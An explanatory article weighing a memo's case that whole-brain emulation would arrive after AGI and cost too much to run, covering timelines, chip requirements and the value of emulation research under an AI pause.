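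Sandberg's median estimate for when whole-brain emulation will first be available is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. Schons optimistically estimates that if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He warns that the costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He also doubts that AI will speed things up as much as some people expect, because the work involves slow physical processing of tissue and dozens of interdependent steps.

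Large brain projects have missed ambitious goals before. The Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with roughly €1 billion for a decade, had some aims related to those of the earlier Blue Brain project. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* reports that several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder to reach than expected, but that researchers now have far better data and working models of small brains.

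*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue, with Sandberg among the participants, about a more ambitious plan that its organiser considered "huge if true". One of the obstacles they discussed was barcoding, which would label neurons with distinctive strands of DNA so that researchers could work out the connections by sequencing instead of tracing them in images. The 2026 memo expresses scepticism about such methods because they would require viruses to infect all 86 billion neurons in a living brain, and nobody has used them to map a whole brain densely.

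Most forecasts put AGI earlier than this, though by very different margins. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. Schons's mouse emulation might still be unfinished in the late 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and found a median date of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Its demanding definition required the AI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

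If AGI takes until 2050 and Schons's optimistic date is right, a human emulation could come first by a few years. According to the memo, the two timelines have essentially no overlap, because its forecast is AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. That seems too strong given the range of expert opinion, but emulation would arrive first only if neuroscience advanced unusually fast and AI unusually slowly. Even then, on the memo's reading, Schons's estimate may be for a generic brain with fixed connections, not a copy of a particular person who can learn.

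AGI could speed up emulation, but emulation would then come second. The memo assumes that a superintelligent AI could trace the brain's connections and design the experiments almost instantly, but would still have to wait for biology. Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature, so learning the rules by which they change would take 3 to 12 months. Testing the method on a mouse and scanning a human would each add two to four months. If nothing overlapped, the total would be 7 to 20 months. The author considers six months possible with a lot of money and luck, but thinks more than a year is more realistic and expects emulation to follow AGI by several years.

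### What one copied mind would cost to run

Once built, an emulation would still cost money to run. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need 20,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $40,000 an hour. The memo's range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, or $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

Most of these chips are needed for their memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the computer has to store the strength and recent history of each one. The author estimates that this takes about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes) with learning included. Each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would need about 44,000 chips. The central estimate is lower because the author assumes engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses, reducing the total to about 2 petabytes. That would need 25,000 chips,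 which the author rounds down to 20,000.

Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work properly after such deletions. Removing all the weakest connections would also be a systematic change, so it could alter the copy's character.

The estimate also assumes that the software updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, instead of 10,000 times a second. This saves much computation because most neurons are silent most of the time, but no one has tested this method across tens of thousands of chips. The largest existing simulation gives some reason for doubt. In 2024 it ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 processors and took about two minutes to simulate one second of brain activity.

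Speed is another limit. The chips would have to finish each step of the simulation together, and each step represents 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity. To run at *N* times human speed, they would have to complete every step in

100/*N* microseconds.

The author estimates that the neuron calculations alone would take about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, the chips would have 20 microseconds, which leaves some time to exchange signals. At ten times human speed they would have only 10, which isn't enough. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times, they would have a tenth of a microsecond, less than the time it takes to send one message across the network.

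If this is right, it weakens Eth's argument considerably. He expects fast-thinking emulations to solve the problems of de novo AGI before anyone builds it carelessly, but the emulations would be few, expensive and only slightly faster than people. At one to five times human speed, an hour of an emulation's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. The memo's author thinks purpose-built AI would be cheaper still by several orders of magnitude.

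The main weakness of this comparison is that it applies today's prices to a machine that may be decades away. If the price of computing halved every two years, an emulation running at five times human speed would match the $200 professional's cost per hour of work in about 11 years. Specialised chips might also be much faster. But cheaper computing would benefit AI too, so emulations could become affordable and still not be able to compete with AI for ordinary work.

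The author used Claude extensively for the calculations and the writing, and Claude wrote most of the appendices with the detailed working. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce, but several inputs are guesses. An early commenter agreed with the conclusion and said almost nobody was reading the memo, so the figures may have had little outside scrutiny.

### Whether a pause in AI would change the answer

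The memo concludes that emulation would come too late and cost too much to make the arrival of AGI safer. It also gives reasons to doubt that copied people would be more trustworthy than AI systems. Researchers can inspect a language model's internal state more easily than an emulation's, and will have tested the model far more. Small errors in the learning rules might leave the copied person "effectively drunk or insane". Researchers who only want to learn about human values can ask living people or study language models trained on human writing.

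The author makes an exception for a world that has agreed to stop developing more powerful AI. Governments might then have time to build emulations before the agreement collapsed. To estimate the benefit of spending $100 million on emulation research now, the author multiplies three rough guesses:

- a 1 per cent chance that the world agrees to such a pause and that emulations would be useful in it;
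- a 0.3 per cent chance that the money makes the difference between having emulations in time and not having them;
- a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they do arrive in time.

The result is a risk reduction of about three in a million. The second guess is so low because the author expects $100 million to bring emulation forward by only about nine days. Someone who thought a pause was ten times as likely would get an answer ten times as large, so the calculation is more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for getting a reliable figure.

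A decades-long pause would help emulation much more than a one-year pause. Emulations would also compete mainly with human researchers, because more powerful AI would be illegal. Eth's plan would then look more practical, since the emulations would have time to study de novo AGI before anyone was allowed to build it.

But the net-harm essay treats emulation research as a form of AGI research and predicts that its discoveries would make any pause harder to maintain. Governments that wanted to permit one and ban the other would have to decide how much researchers could discover about the brain's learning rules. With too little knowledge, researchers would produce emulations that couldn't learn, but if they knew enough to make a working emulation, somebody could use the same knowledge to build a brain-inspired machine with no sympathy.
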